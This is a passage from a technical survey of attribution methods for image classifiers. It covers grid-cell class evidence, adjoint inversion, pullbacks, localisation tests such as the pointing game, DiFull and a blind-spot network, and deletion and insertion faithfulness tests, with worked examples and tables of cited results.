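|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 78.4 | 44.0 | 55.3 | 24.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 33.7 | 34.5 | 28.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 83.7 | 58.3 | 55.2 | 34.7 |
| Swin | 83.1 | 75.2 | 89.2 | 35.8 |
| MaxViT | 84.7 | 77.3 | 90.3 | 37.9 |

The last column is evidence that deep layers keep some information about the background. With the object hidden, the surroundings still produced the correct class somewhere in the image in a quarter to more than a third of cases. For some classes this almost always happened. After Karjauv covered the objects in the basketball photographs, Swin and MaxViT still detected "basketball" in at least 96% of them, probably because the players and the court were visible.

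In Swin and MaxViT, a cell's position is also an unreliable guide to where its evidence came from. Both use attention, which lets distant positions exchange information. Their background cells contained the correct class in about 90% of images, but in fewer than 40% when the object was covered. Much of the evidence in those cells had therefore come from the object.

Covering an object can itself change the scores, though. In one photograph of a garden spider, ResNet-50 labelled the surrounding cells "spider web". When Karjauv removed the spider with an image generator, these cells kept their label. But when a plain patch covered the place where the spider had been, some of them switched to "garden spider", whatever the patch's colour. This was only one image, but the last column may partly reflect the effect of the patch.

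On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, accuracy ranged from 3.8% to 23.3%. The correct class ranked first in at least one grid cell for 30.6% to 56.9% of the images. This comparison favors the grid, since a match in any of up to 49 cells counts as a success. It shows that individual cells often retain evidence for the correct class, but it doesn't show that anyone could tell which cell to trust without knowing the answer.

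Local evidence can arise even when the training labels don't include object locations. Karjauv made images with three to five symbols each and labelled every training image with one of them, chosen at random. A ResNet-18 trained on these images matched the chosen label about 26% of the time, the best possible result from naming one visible symbol. Yet 94% of the cells that overlapped a symbol got a correct local label.

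The method depends on a linear last layer. When Karjauv replaced that layer with a three-layer network in a ResNet-18, accuracy on whole images rose slightly, from 70.5% to 71.4%, but the share of object cells assigned the correct class fell from 52.8% to 16.3%. With the three-layer network, the local scores no longer add up to the class score, and the new layers may rely on combinations of features that appear only after averaging.

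### Tracing one channel back to pixels

A grid of 49 cells can't show whether a channel responds to a dog's ear or to the sofa behind it. Shu's method, adjoint inversion, turns each channel into a picture at full resolution:

1. Run the photograph through the network and keep the channel's grid of values. Set every other channel in that layer to zero.
2. Send this grid backwards through the network, using the same operations that compute a gradient. Without corrections, the result would be the gradient of half the sum of the channel's squared values, so it would show which pixel changes make the channel respond more strongly.
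3. Correct the signal at each boundary where the network had reduced the image's resolution, and again when the signal reaches the pixels. Going backwards, each reduction fills the gaps between values with zeros, which can leave a regular pattern of spikes.

The correction treats each grid v in the backward signal separately:

v → γ × (v − mean of v) / (standard deviation of v) + β

The correction subtracts each grid's average and gives every grid the same contrast, apart from a learned scale γ and a learned offset β. Shu trains only these scales and offsets, leaving the classifier unchanged and aiming to make the channel pictures, weighted by how active each channel is, add up to the original photograph. On pet photographs with ResNet-50, the corrections raised the similarity between this weighted sum and the photograph from 0.119 to 0.482, where 1 means identical.

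To get a picture for class j, Shu multiplies each channel picture Vₖ by the class's weight for that channel and adds the results:

Pⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ Vₖ

Shu also sums the channels with positive weights separately from those with negative weights. If the deep layers had already removed the background, both sums should lack it. If the classifier selected the object's channels, the positive sum should look like the object and the negative sum like something else.

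### Two whole scenes that cancel

In Shu's examples, the positive and negative partial sums both showed the whole scene and looked almost the same. Shu measured the share of each picture's energy (its squared pixel values) that fell on the object. For ConvNeXt on photographs of birds, the share was 0.425 for each partial sum but 0.722 for their total. The objects covered roughly 40% to 55% of the images in Shu's tests, so the partial sums didn't favour the bird. The pattern was the same for three other convolutional networks and for photographs of pets.

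Shu's explanation is destructive interference, in which the backgrounds in the positive and negative sums cancel each other. A small example has one object pixel, one background pixel and two channels with weights 1 and −1.

| | Object pixel | Background pixel | Share of energy on object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sum | 11 | 10 | 55% |
| Negative sum | −8 | −9 | 44% |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 90% |

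Each channel contains the object and the background in similar amounts. Subtraction removes most of what the channels share, and the remaining difference lies mainly on the object. The total is also much fainter than either sum. Shu's published examples don't show this difference in brightness because Shu rescaled each picture separately for display.

A classifier can predict well without this cancellation. If the background adds 4 to every class score, the softmax probabilities don't change, so no weights have to cancel it. The predictions also don't determine which weights are positive and which are negative. Suppose the weights in the example belong to class A, and class B has weights of −1 and 1. Adding 2 to all four weights changes both class scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same. But the weights for A are now 3 and 1, there is no negative sum, and A's picture is (41, 39),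 which shows the whole scene. The difference between the pictures for A and B is (6, 2) both before and after the change.

So the focus on the object is a property of the comparison between classes, and a single class's picture shows it only for some weights. Ordinary training probably produces such weights. In plain gradient descent, the updates to a channel's weights sum to zero across the classes, so training doesn't add a common amount to all of them. Still, a picture of the difference between two classes would be a safer basis for Shu's argument.

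### Do the corrections add the scene?

The corrections may favour pictures of the whole scene because Shu trains them to reproduce the photograph. Shu calls the method "hallucination-free" because a scale and an offset can't draw an edge. This is true of each correction on its own, but an offset adds signal at positions where the channel had none, and the layers closer to the image can turn that signal into a pattern that depends on the photograph. Shu proves only that edges in the finished channel picture lie on or next to pixels that affect the network's first stage, and these pixels usually make up almost the entire photograph.

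Another concern is that equal contrast makes a faint trace of the background as visible as a strong one, and Shu accepts that it may flatten channels that respond in only a few places. It also lets a barely active channel contribute as much to the class picture as a very active one with the same weight. The class picture is therefore not the gradient of the class score, although Shu presents the split into positive and negative sums as an algebraic property of the classifier.

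To test the effect of training, Shu measured how widely the energy in the channel pictures was spread, on a scale from 0 (a single pixel) to 1 (perfectly even). On the bird photographs, the trained corrections gave 0.894, untrained ones 0.869 and random ones 0.870. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, energy spread evenly over about a third of the pixels would score 0.894, and over about a quarter, 0.869. Training to reproduce the photograph therefore doesn't explain why the pictures are diffuse. However, the untrained pictures hardly resembled the photographs, with a similarity of 0.014 compared with 0.378 after training. Diffuse noise would also score highly for spread, so the result doesn't show that each channel contains the scene.

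Shu also trained corrections with a penalty for diffuse channel pictures. With a weak penalty, the spread for birds fell to 0.739, equivalent to about 6% of the pixels, while the similarity to the photograph rose to 0.472. How much of the scene appears in each channel therefore depends considerably on how one trains the corrections.

A further control measured how much the channel pictures of one photograph have in common. A single shared pattern accounted for 77.4% of their energy for birds and 95.9% for pets with ResNet-50. When Shu scrambled the pictures in various ways, the highest shares were 15.2% and 19.7%. The channel pictures clearly share a scene, but these controls can't show where it comes from, because they alter the pictures only after the tracing. Every channel's signal passes back through the same early layers, which could supply the scene. One could test this by scrambling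 the weights of the deep layers and repeating the tracing. If the pictures still showed the whole scene, the deep channels could not be its source.

The best evidence that the pictures contain information about the classifier comes from switching channels off. Shu outlined the tail of one Birman cat in a single photograph and ranked the channels by how much of each picture's energy fell inside the outline. Shu then set channels to zero in that order for every Birman test image. With 70% of the channels off, the average probability of "Birman" was 0.61 if the tail channels were zeroed first, 0.83 if the order was random and 0.88 if the tail channels were zeroed last.

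This affects the classifier itself, so the corrections can't have produced the difference. It shows that channels respond more to some regions than others in ways that matter for the class, even if each channel also carries some information about the scene. But it covers only one breed and one outline, and it doesn't test cancellation. Ranking the channels by their ordinary activity around the tail might work just as well.

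The channels are also highly redundant. Using a random tenth of ConvNeXt's channels gave 87.51% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 88.23% for all channels. Shu takes this as a sign that every channel holds the whole scene. But Shu trained a new last layer for each selection, and channels can duplicate information about the classes without containing any background. The redundancy varies. Using only a random tenth of ResNet-18's channels reduced accuracy on dog breeds from 78.62% to 65.30%.

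### Editing the background directly

Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, now uses inverted pictures only to suggest hypotheses. To test cancellation, Shu changes the texture of the background and measures how much the classifier's output shifts through the channels with positive weights (t₊) and through those with negative weights (t₋). The measure is

R = (t₊ + t₋)² / (t₊² + t₋²)

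Complete cancellation gives 0, and equal shifts in the same direction give 2. A value of 1 means the two groups neither cancel nor reinforce each other overall. Shifts of 5 and −4, which nearly cancel, give about 0.02.

For ResNet-18 on 444 photographs of pets, R was 0.906. The background cancels only slightly, whereas the earlier claim was that it vanishes when the two groups are added. One experiment measures a reaction to edits, and the other measures the energy in a reconstructed picture. The edits are the better guide to what the classifier does because they need no trained corrections.

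Cancellation can also strengthen when accuracy falls, although Shu's earlier paper attributed failures on corrupted images to a breakdown of interference. In the later experiments, blurring the pet photographs cut accuracy from 87.6% to 25.9%, but R fell to 0.619, which means stronger cancellation. The background's net effect on the output still grew because the shifts within each group became larger.

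Cancellation is not common to all image networks, either. In a small Swin network, the two groups reinforced each other (R = 1.113). In a vision transformer, which uses attention throughout, random changes cancelled about as much as changes to the background texture did. When Shu applied adjoint inversion to a vision transformer, the total no longer favoured the object more than both partial sums did.

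These results count against the first half of the spatial assumption, since information about the background clearly reaches the last layer. They don't settle how the classifier limits the influence of that information. Cancellation within a class's weights contributes in some networks. Averaging also weakens any local signal, and softmax removes whatever all the classes share.

### Sharper maps, but less overlap

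Shu also turned the class picture into an ordinary attribution map by taking the size of its values at each pixel. Shu compared this map with those from Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++, a variant that gives positions unequal weight when it averages gradients, using the same ConvNeXt network for all four methods. Each cell of the table gives the result for birds, then pets. Lower is better for deletion, and higher is better for the rest. Pointing measures whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object, and region overlap compares the whole highlighted area with the object's outline.

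| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Pointing | Region overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 / 0.746 | 0.489 / 0.641 | 0.614 / 0.379 | 0.401 / 0.294 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.628 / 0.698 | 0.409 / 0.654 | 0.705 / 0.347 | 0.345 / 0.245 |
| Score-CAM | 0.573 / 0.740 | 0.426 / 0.571 | 0.544 / 0.409 | 0.576 / 0.470 |
| Adjoint inversion | 0.762 / 0.817 | 0.164 / 0.384 | 0.888 / 0.460 | 0.319 / 0.428 |

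Adjoint inversion scored best on insertion, deletion and pointing for both datasets. Score-CAM scored best on region overlap, where adjoint inversion came last for birds. Shu attributes the overlap results to adjoint inversion's maps concentrating on edges and distinctive parts, while Score-CAM's smooth patches fill more of the outline. This is plausible, and it means a low overlap score doesn't make the map wrong about the classifier.

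Adjoint inversion's pointing result for pets is less impressive than its rank suggests. If the animals cover 40% to 55% of the image, a randomly chosen pixel would land on them about as often as the method's did. Its result for birds, 0.888, is far above that level.

All three competing methods start from a coarse grid and enlarge it, so they can't rank neighbouring pixels very differently. Adjoint inversion works at the level of pixels, as plain and integrated gradients do. Comparing it with those two methods would show how much of its advantage comes from the corrections rather than from finer resolution.

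### Pullbacks

One can also change the backward pass without training anything. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, start from the fact that, for a linear model, the weights themselves are the explanation. Apart from biases, a deep network's output can be written as

f(x) = W(x) x

where the matrix W(x) depends on the input because the input determines, for instance, which units are on. The **pullback** of a class is that class's row of W(x), the weights that the network effectively applies to the pixels of this photograph. Multiplying the pullback by the pixel values gives scores that add up to the class score, again apart from biases.

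Unlike the pullback, the gradient includes how W(x) changes with the input. SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, multiplies its input z by a gate σ(z) between 0 and 1. At z = −2, the gate is 0.12, and the pullback uses this value because it is the weight applied at this input. The gradient measures the effect of a small change in z, and it is −0.09 because a small increase in z makes the output more negative.

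For ReLU networks the two are identical, since each unit is either on or off. Satkiewicz and colleagues therefore soften the gates only in the backward pass, which leaves the predictions unchanged. In one version, with their usual setting, a unit with an input of −0.3 passes back 31% of the signal instead of none. They justify this as an estimate of the average pullback over slightly different inputs, which assumes that the units vary independently. The drawback is that the explanation gives some credit to patterns whose units contributed nothing to this photograph's score.

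They replaced gradients with pullbacks in four explanation methods and tested them on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two convolutional networks and a transformer. Across five measures, pullbacks did better in 46 of 60 comparisons and worse in seven, with no clear difference in the remaining seven. The gains were less consistent for the transformer, which accounted for five of the seven worse results. Because the convolutional networks used ReLU, the improvements in 33 of their 40 comparisons come from the softened gates, not from the difference between a pullback and a gradient.

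Pullbacks share two limitations with the gradient. They give weight to suppressor variables, and the pullback of a single class score changes if one adds the same function to every class score.

PullbackAscent, one of the four pullback methods tested, moves the photograph a few steps along the pullback, recomputing the pullback at each step, and uses the total change as the explanation. The changes are often recognisable. With "ostrich" as the target, necks, eyes and beaks appeared in photographs that contained no ostrich. Following the ordinary gradient instead mostly produced noise.

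But the maps for different classes also became more alike. On ResNet50, the average similarity between the map for the target class and the map for a random other class was 0.212, compared with 0.002 when the steps followed the gradient. Satkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the method reuses features that several classes share. An ostrich's beak drawn onto a picture of a church helps show what the network has learned, because it reveals what the ostrich class's weights favour near that picture, but it doesn't show that the original picture contained evidence for an ostrich.

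## Localisation tests: does the map fall on the right place?

Adjoint inversion's maps pointed to birds more reliably than Score-CAM's but overlapped less with the birds' outlines. The results can differ because each localisation measure uses a different part of the map.

### Three measures on one grid

The grid below is a tiny attribution map. The object covers the five cells in bold. The smallest box around the object covers six cells, in the first three columns of rows 2 and 3.

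| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Row 2 | 1 | **5** | **4** | 0 |
| Row 3 | **2** | **6** | **3** | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the pointing game, this map scores 0 because its highest value, the 7 in the corner, isn't on the object. A method's final score is its share of hits over many images.

The share of attribution inside the box is the sum of the values in the box divided by the sum of all values, or 21/30 = 0.70 in this example. If a map has negative values, researchers usually count only the positive ones.

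Measuring overlap with a mask (intersection over union) requires a threshold to turn the map into a region. Keeping every cell with at least half the highest value leaves four cells (7, 5, 4 and 6). Three of them lie on the object, and the kept cells and the object together cover six cells, so the overlap is 3/6 = 0.5.

One map therefore scores 0, 0.70 and 0.5. Lowering the corner value from 7 to 5 would turn the miss into a hit but raise the share only to 0.75. The share also depends on object size. A uniform map would put 6/16 = 0.375 of its attribution in this box, and more in a larger one.

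Overlap depends heavily on the threshold. In the grid, keeping cells above 30% of the maximum gives an overlap of 0.67, and keeping those above 80% gives 0.17. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) found a similar drop on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Grad-CAM's overlap with the objects' boxes fell from 38.8% at a threshold of 0.3 to 10.2% at 0.7. FullGradCAM, which combines gradients from many layers, had the highest overlap at every threshold. But when Zhang and Günther removed the highest-scoring 10% or 30% of pixels, FullGradCAM did slightly worse than Grad-CAM, and their own method, FAME, did best. They point out that not every part of an object matters for classification, so a correct map can get a poor overlap score.

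### How the settings change the winner

Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, varied such choices systematically. From each object's outline they derived four versions of the right place: the whole region, its boundary, its box and a small spot. They used four measures, the three above and one based on distance, and calculated each in two ways. The thresholded version keeps only the top 10% of cells. The continuous version uses the attribution values directly. For overlap, it is

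Σ min(Aᵢ, Gᵢ) / Σ max(Aᵢ, Gᵢ)

where Aᵢ is the attribution of cell i and Gᵢ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. With the values in the grid scaled to a maximum of 1, this gives 0.44.

The table averages their results over the four versions of the right place. Each cell gives the continuous score, then the thresholded one. A score of zero is the average for the four methods on that dataset, and higher is better. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a more detailed gradient-based map.

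| Dataset | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | 0.01 / 0.17 | 0.23 / 0.18 | 0.73 / 0.40 | −0.97 / −0.76 |
| Solid shapes | 0.33 / 0.85 | −0.56 / 0.42 | 0.94 / −0.70 | −0.71 / −0.57 |
| Brain scans | −0.07 / 1.08 | 1.29 / 0.36 | −0.75 / −0.87 | −0.46 / −0.57 |
| Chest scans | −0.68 / −0.22 | −0.65 / −0.17 | 0.43 / −0.34 | 0.91 / 0.72 |

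On the solid shapes, integrated gradients dropped from first to last when the measures used a threshold. On the brain scans, the threshold moved Grad-CAM into first place, ahead of Guided Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM scored better with a threshold on all four datasets, probably because the threshold removes the wide, faint edges of its maps, which extend past the object's outline. The plain gradient ranked first on the chest scans and scored badly on the other datasets.

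Which version of the right place suited a method best also depended on the threshold. It changed for one of the four methods on the flat shapes, one on the brain scans, two on the solid shapes and three on the chest scans. A researcher who reports one measure with one setting can therefore make almost any method the winner, even unintentionally. Karagoz and colleagues recommend using several measures and showing how the results vary with the threshold.

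### When the evidence lies outside the box

A more basic problem, which better settings don't remove, is that all three measures assume the model's evidence lies on the annotated object. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) point out in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that neural networks also rely on context.

Suppose a classifier gets 60% of its evidence for "train" from the train and 40% from the tracks. An accurate map puts 60% of its attribution inside the train's box and scores 0.60. A map that wrongly puts all of its attribution there scores 1, so the less accurate map gets the higher score.

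The annotator's outline, used as the map, can get a perfect score on the pointing, box and mask measures without any classifier. These measures therefore favour methods that find features associated with a class over methods that track the model's decision. Class association embedding trained on true labels could do very well on them, whatever the classifier relies on. The measures also penalise maps that give any credit to a suppressor variable in the background.

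This is a drawback when researchers treat a better localisation score as evidence that a map describes the classifier better, but not when someone only wants to find tumours.

### More attribution on the tumour

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested that inference on 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients with three types of tumour. Radiologists had outlined every tumour. Akter and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 in the ordinary way and another with an extra objective meant to make its Grad-CAM maps consistent, so that flipping a scan flips its map. They did not use the outlines to train either network.

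The table gives averages over five splits of the patients. The last three rows measure faithfulness.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the extra objective |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Pointing | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of attribution on the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

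Both localisation scores improved by clearly more than their variation between splits. Insertion improved and deletion got worse, each by 0.05, less than the variation between splits. So the extra objective moved the maps towards the tumours with no clear change in faithfulness, which justifies the warning in the paper's title for this case. The study covers one dataset, one type of network, one attribution method and one random seed.

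The results for pituitary tumours suggest why a network can classify accurately even when its map misses the tumour. Both networks identified this type in about 94% to 95% of cases, but the highest point of the map lay on the tumour in only 7% of scans with ordinary training and 13% with the extra objective. Earlier research had shown that parts of the scan outside the tumour can predict its type in this dataset, partly because of how the slices were chosen. The pituitary gland sits at the base of the brain, so the surrounding anatomy may well reveal the tumour type. If the network uses that anatomy, a map that misses the tumour could correctly show what the network relied on.

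Since the tumours are already outlined, one could cover each of them and measure how much each network's accuracy falls. A larger fall for the second network would suggest that the extra objective had changed what that network relies on. If accuracy fell equally for both, the objective would have mainly changed the maps.

### A fixed map in the centre

A map can also fall on the right place because people tend to film and photograph things in the middle of the frame. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) checked in *READ* how well a map could do from this tendency alone. READ is an attribution method for video classifiers that process a clip patch by patch while updating a running summary of it. They tested it on 300 clips of people handling objects, with boxes marking the hands and objects.

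The control is a fixed map, brightest in the centre of the frame, that depends on neither the clip nor the model. In the table, overlap compares the brightest quarter of each map with the boxes over the whole clip. Layer-CAM is a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each position separately, and MambaLRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to this kind of network. The last column gives the correlation between the maps for the predicted class and the runner-up.

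| Map | Pointing | Overlap | Share inside boxes | Correlation with runner-up's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed centre | 0.70 | 0.32 | not given | 1.00 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| MambaLRP | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| READ | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.45 |

The fixed map scored higher than Layer-CAM on both pointing and overlap. It tied with integrated gradients on pointing and scored higher on overlap. MambaLRP and READ were clearly better than the fixed map at pointing, but led it by only 0.03 and 0.01 on overlap, respectively. Without this control, a pointing score of 0.70 would look like decent evidence that a method works. The random map's share of 0.49 shows that the boxes cover about half the frame, which makes them easy to hit.

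The fixed map did not help locate steps in time. On instructional videos, Trędowicz and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring frame fell within the step that the annotators had marked. READ succeeded for 53% to 59% of clips and a random choice for 44% to 52%, depending on the size of the network. The fixed map succeeded for 7%, but it is equally bright in every frame, so that figure probably reflects only how the software breaks ties.

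Attribution methods can also be biased towards particular positions. On a third set of videos, with the same size of network as in the table, Layer-CAM gave the first frame the highest score in 86.7% of clips, MambaLRP in 67.0% and READ in 28.0%, compared with 6.2% expected by chance. This type of network processes the first frame immediately before it reads out the class, and Trędowicz and colleagues trace the bias to that order. If the important event often came first in a set of test videos, this bias would inflate the methods' scores.

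Scrambling the network's weights reveals whether a map is fixed, because a fixed map stays the same. The maps from all four real methods changed almost completely, with correlations of at most 0.06 between the old and new versions. These maps therefore depend on the network, even where the centre map localises as well or better.

### Comparing the maps for two classes

If a map explains why the network chose one class over another, it should change when the user asks about the other class. MambaLRP had the best pointing score, but its maps for the top two classes were almost as similar to each other as Layer-CAM's were.

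The difference between MambaLRP and Layer-CAM grew when Trędowicz and colleagues replaced the runner-up with a random class. The correlation fell to −0.09 for MambaLRP and −0.03 for READ but stayed at 0.70 for Layer-CAM. So Layer-CAM produces much the same map whichever class the user asks about, whereas MambaLRP produces similar maps mainly for similar classes.

That similarity needn't be a mistake. The classes in this dataset are actions, such as pushing something, rather than objects. The runner-up is likely to be a related action involving the same hands and object, so the two class scores can draw on much the same evidence, as with the three types of elephant.

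Box measures can't detect any of this, because the boxes are the same for both actions. Comparing classes favours methods that track the choice between them, but a low correlation between the maps isn't enough on its own, because fresh random noise for each class would also give a correlation near zero. Integrated gradients had the lowest correlation with the runner-up's map, yet it pointed to the boxes no more often than the fixed centre map did.

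### Grids of disconnected pictures

Another approach is to build images in which the right place is known in advance. In the grid pointing game, four photographs of different classes form a two-by-two grid. The score for a class is the share of all positive attribution that falls on its own photograph:

score = positive attribution on the class's photograph / positive attribution on the whole grid

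A map that spreads attribution evenly scores 0.25. The test uses only photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence when each is shown alone, so each should contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others.

This test counts the whole photograph as the right place, so it allows for context. Methods that find class features and methods that track the decision can both do well on it. But features in one photograph can still affect the class score for another, as Rao and colleagues show with a grid containing two breeds of dog. A map that marks both dogs loses points, although it may correctly show what affected the score.

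A version of the test called DiFull therefore cuts the connections between the photographs. The convolutional layers process each photograph separately, and each photograph has its own classification head, the final part of the network that computes the class scores. The score for the top-left class then depends only on the top-left photograph, so attribution anywhere else is certainly wrong. The bottom-right photograph shows the same class, so a method that marks features of the class whether or not the network used them will mark both photographs.

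Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 maps per method in each test, using VGG11 and ResNet18. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the tests to seven networks and found the same pattern.

Grad-CAM did well on the ordinary grid, but on the disconnected one it marked both copies of the repeated class. Gradient-based methods were almost perfect on the disconnected grid, because the gradient with respect to a disconnected photograph is exactly zero. On the ordinary grid, their positive pixel-level attribution was nearly as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it.

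Noise partly explains this second result. In a grid of two photographs, for example, the positive and negative scores might add up to +60 and −50 on the correct photograph, and to +50 and −55 on the other. The test counts only positive attribution, so the score is 60/110 ≈ 0.55. Averaging the scores within each photograph first leaves a total of 10 on the correct one and −5 on the other, which raises the score to 1.

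Blurring the maps had a similar effect in practice. On VGG11, strongly blurred integrated gradients localised better than Grad-CAM. The correlation between the two methods' scores also rose from 0.34 to 0.80, so they tended to succeed and fail on the same grids. The blur kernel was 257 pixels wide, wider than each 224-pixel photograph, so this result shows that the method can find the right photograph but doesn't show that it can find the right part of it. Blurring gradient times input helped on VGG11 but not on ResNet18.

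Much of Grad-CAM's advantage on the ordinary grid also came from the layer at which it is applied. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the last convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM usually operates, the two methods localised about equally well. Many studies compare one method's explanation of the whole network with another's explanation of the last few layers, which is a much easier task.

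In the 2023 tests, layer-wise relevance propagation did best overall on the ordinary grid, but only with settings that favour positive contributions on the way back to the pixels. With settings that treat positive and negative contributions alike, it localised poorly at the pixel level. The score ignores negative attribution, so it suits methods that suppress negative contributions, even though these are part of the network's calculation. Rao and colleagues also show that one can rewrite a network without changing its output so that layer-wise relevance propagation marks pixels that have no influence on the output.

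The disconnected grid favours methods that track the decision. A method that finds class features fails because it marks the second copy, even though that photograph does show the class. But any method that multiplies something by the gradient passes easily, and a map that coloured the whole connected photograph evenly would score 1. Rao and colleagues therefore treat the test as necessary but not sufficient.

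### A network that can't see the bottom of the picture

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built the blind spot into a classifier. They took a version of VGG16 whose last convolutional layer outputs grids of 14 by 14 cells, and permanently set to zero all weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the next layer. The bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the picture, therefore can't affect the output. After training on ImageNet, the network was still a realistic classifier, with 66.5% accuracy compared with 71.5% for the same network without the blind spot.

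They made two sets of test images with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the blind spot. The first set combines pairs of ImageNet photographs, and the second comes from an image generator. For each map they calculated

100 × (size of the map in the blind spot) / (size of the whole map)

where size means the square root of the sum of squared values. This isn't a percentage of the attribution. A completely even map would score 49, because the square root of 54/224 is 0.49. A correct map scores 0. The table adds the even map for comparison.

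| Method | Combined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Even map | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Seven of the eight methods highlighted an area that the network cannot use. Eigen-CAM did worse than a uniform map. It finds the dominant pattern in the feature maps without using a class score, so it cannot identify which parts the network ignores.

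The other methods fail because they give each feature map a single weight and apply it at every position. Suppose a feature map has the value 2 at a visible position and 6 at a hidden one, and the gradient of the class score is 1 at the visible position and 0 at the hidden one. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients to get a weight of ½ and multiplies the feature map by it, giving (1, 3), which is brightest at the hidden position. HiResCAM multiplies each value by the gradient at its own position, giving (2, 0).

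Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that the problem doesn't depend on unlucky training. For a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, in which half of the last feature maps are cut off, Grad-CAM's expected score is positive wherever the image contains any activity, hidden or not. The proof covers only untrained networks, so they also needed the experiment.

Like the disconnected grid, this test favours methods that track the decision. Grad-CAM highlights features of the class at the bottom of the picture, but those features didn't affect the output. A box drawn around both objects would have hidden this mistake and raised Grad-CAM's score for highlighting the second one. HiResCAM's zero follows directly from its formula, though, and the test doesn't check whether its map is correct in the visible part.

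The mistake can occur only if the later layers treat positions differently. Global average pooling followed by a linear last layer, as in ResNet, treats all positions the same, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map. The two methods had identical overlap scores at every threshold in Zhang and Günther's ImageNet comparison.

A bright cell may not reflect the pixels beneath it, as in the attention networks that Karjauv tested. In the network with the blind spot, only the top five of 14 rows feed the output, but those five draw on 76% of the picture. Zhang and Günther traced single cells back to the pixels and found that some responded to a bear's head or ear, and others to most of its body and the background. In deep face-recognition networks, cells along the top edge responded mainly to the middle of the face. Enlarging such a grid to the size of the photograph can therefore put a correct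 score in the wrong place.

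## Faithfulness tests: does the map match what the model responds to?

Localisation tests require someone to decide where the evidence should lie and mark it with a box or outline. Faithfulness tests avoid this by changing the input and comparing the model's response with the attribution map. However, Sarpong and Commey note that studies on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is most faithful.

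### Deletion and insertion on four features

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, call deletion the best-known test of this kind. It has four steps:

1. Rank the features by their attribution scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked feature with a value that stands for its absence, and record the model's output.
3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue down the ranking.
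4. Plot the output against the share of features removed, and compute the area under the curve.

A small area is good for deletion. Insertion restores the features in the same order, and there a large area is good.

Take a classifier with four features and two classes:

z_A = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄

z_B = 4x₁ + 2

At the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the scores are 10 and 6, and softmax gives A a probability of 0.98. x₁ adds the same amount to both scores, so it has no effect on the choice between the classes. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give (4, 3, 2, 1) for the score of A (the score map) and (0, 3, 2, 1) for the difference between the scores (the difference map). The table shows deletion with zeros as the replacement values.

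| Features removed | Score of A, score map | Score of A, difference map | Probability of A, score map | Probability of A, difference map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Area | 3.75 | 5.25 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives the areas. For the first column, the area is (10/2 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 0/2) / 4 = 3.75.

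Both maps are correct, but they explain different target scores. The score map does better when the test tracks the score of A, and the difference map does better when the test tracks the probability.

Insertion ranks the two maps the same way as deletion. For the score of A, the insertion areas are 6.25 for the score map and 4.75 for the difference map. For the probability, they are 0.59 and 0.80. When the output is a sum of the features' separate effects, as the score of A is here, the insertion and deletion areas always add up to the same number for every map (10 in this case), so the second test adds no information. The two tests can disagree when features interact.

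### Tracking the label

Another test counts only how many removals it takes to change the label. In the example, the label switches from A to B after three removals with the score map and after two with the difference map. Gevaert and colleagues call this measure Minimal Subset Deletion. They introduced it because removing a pixel can leave the predicted class's score almost unchanged while raising another class's score enough to change the label.

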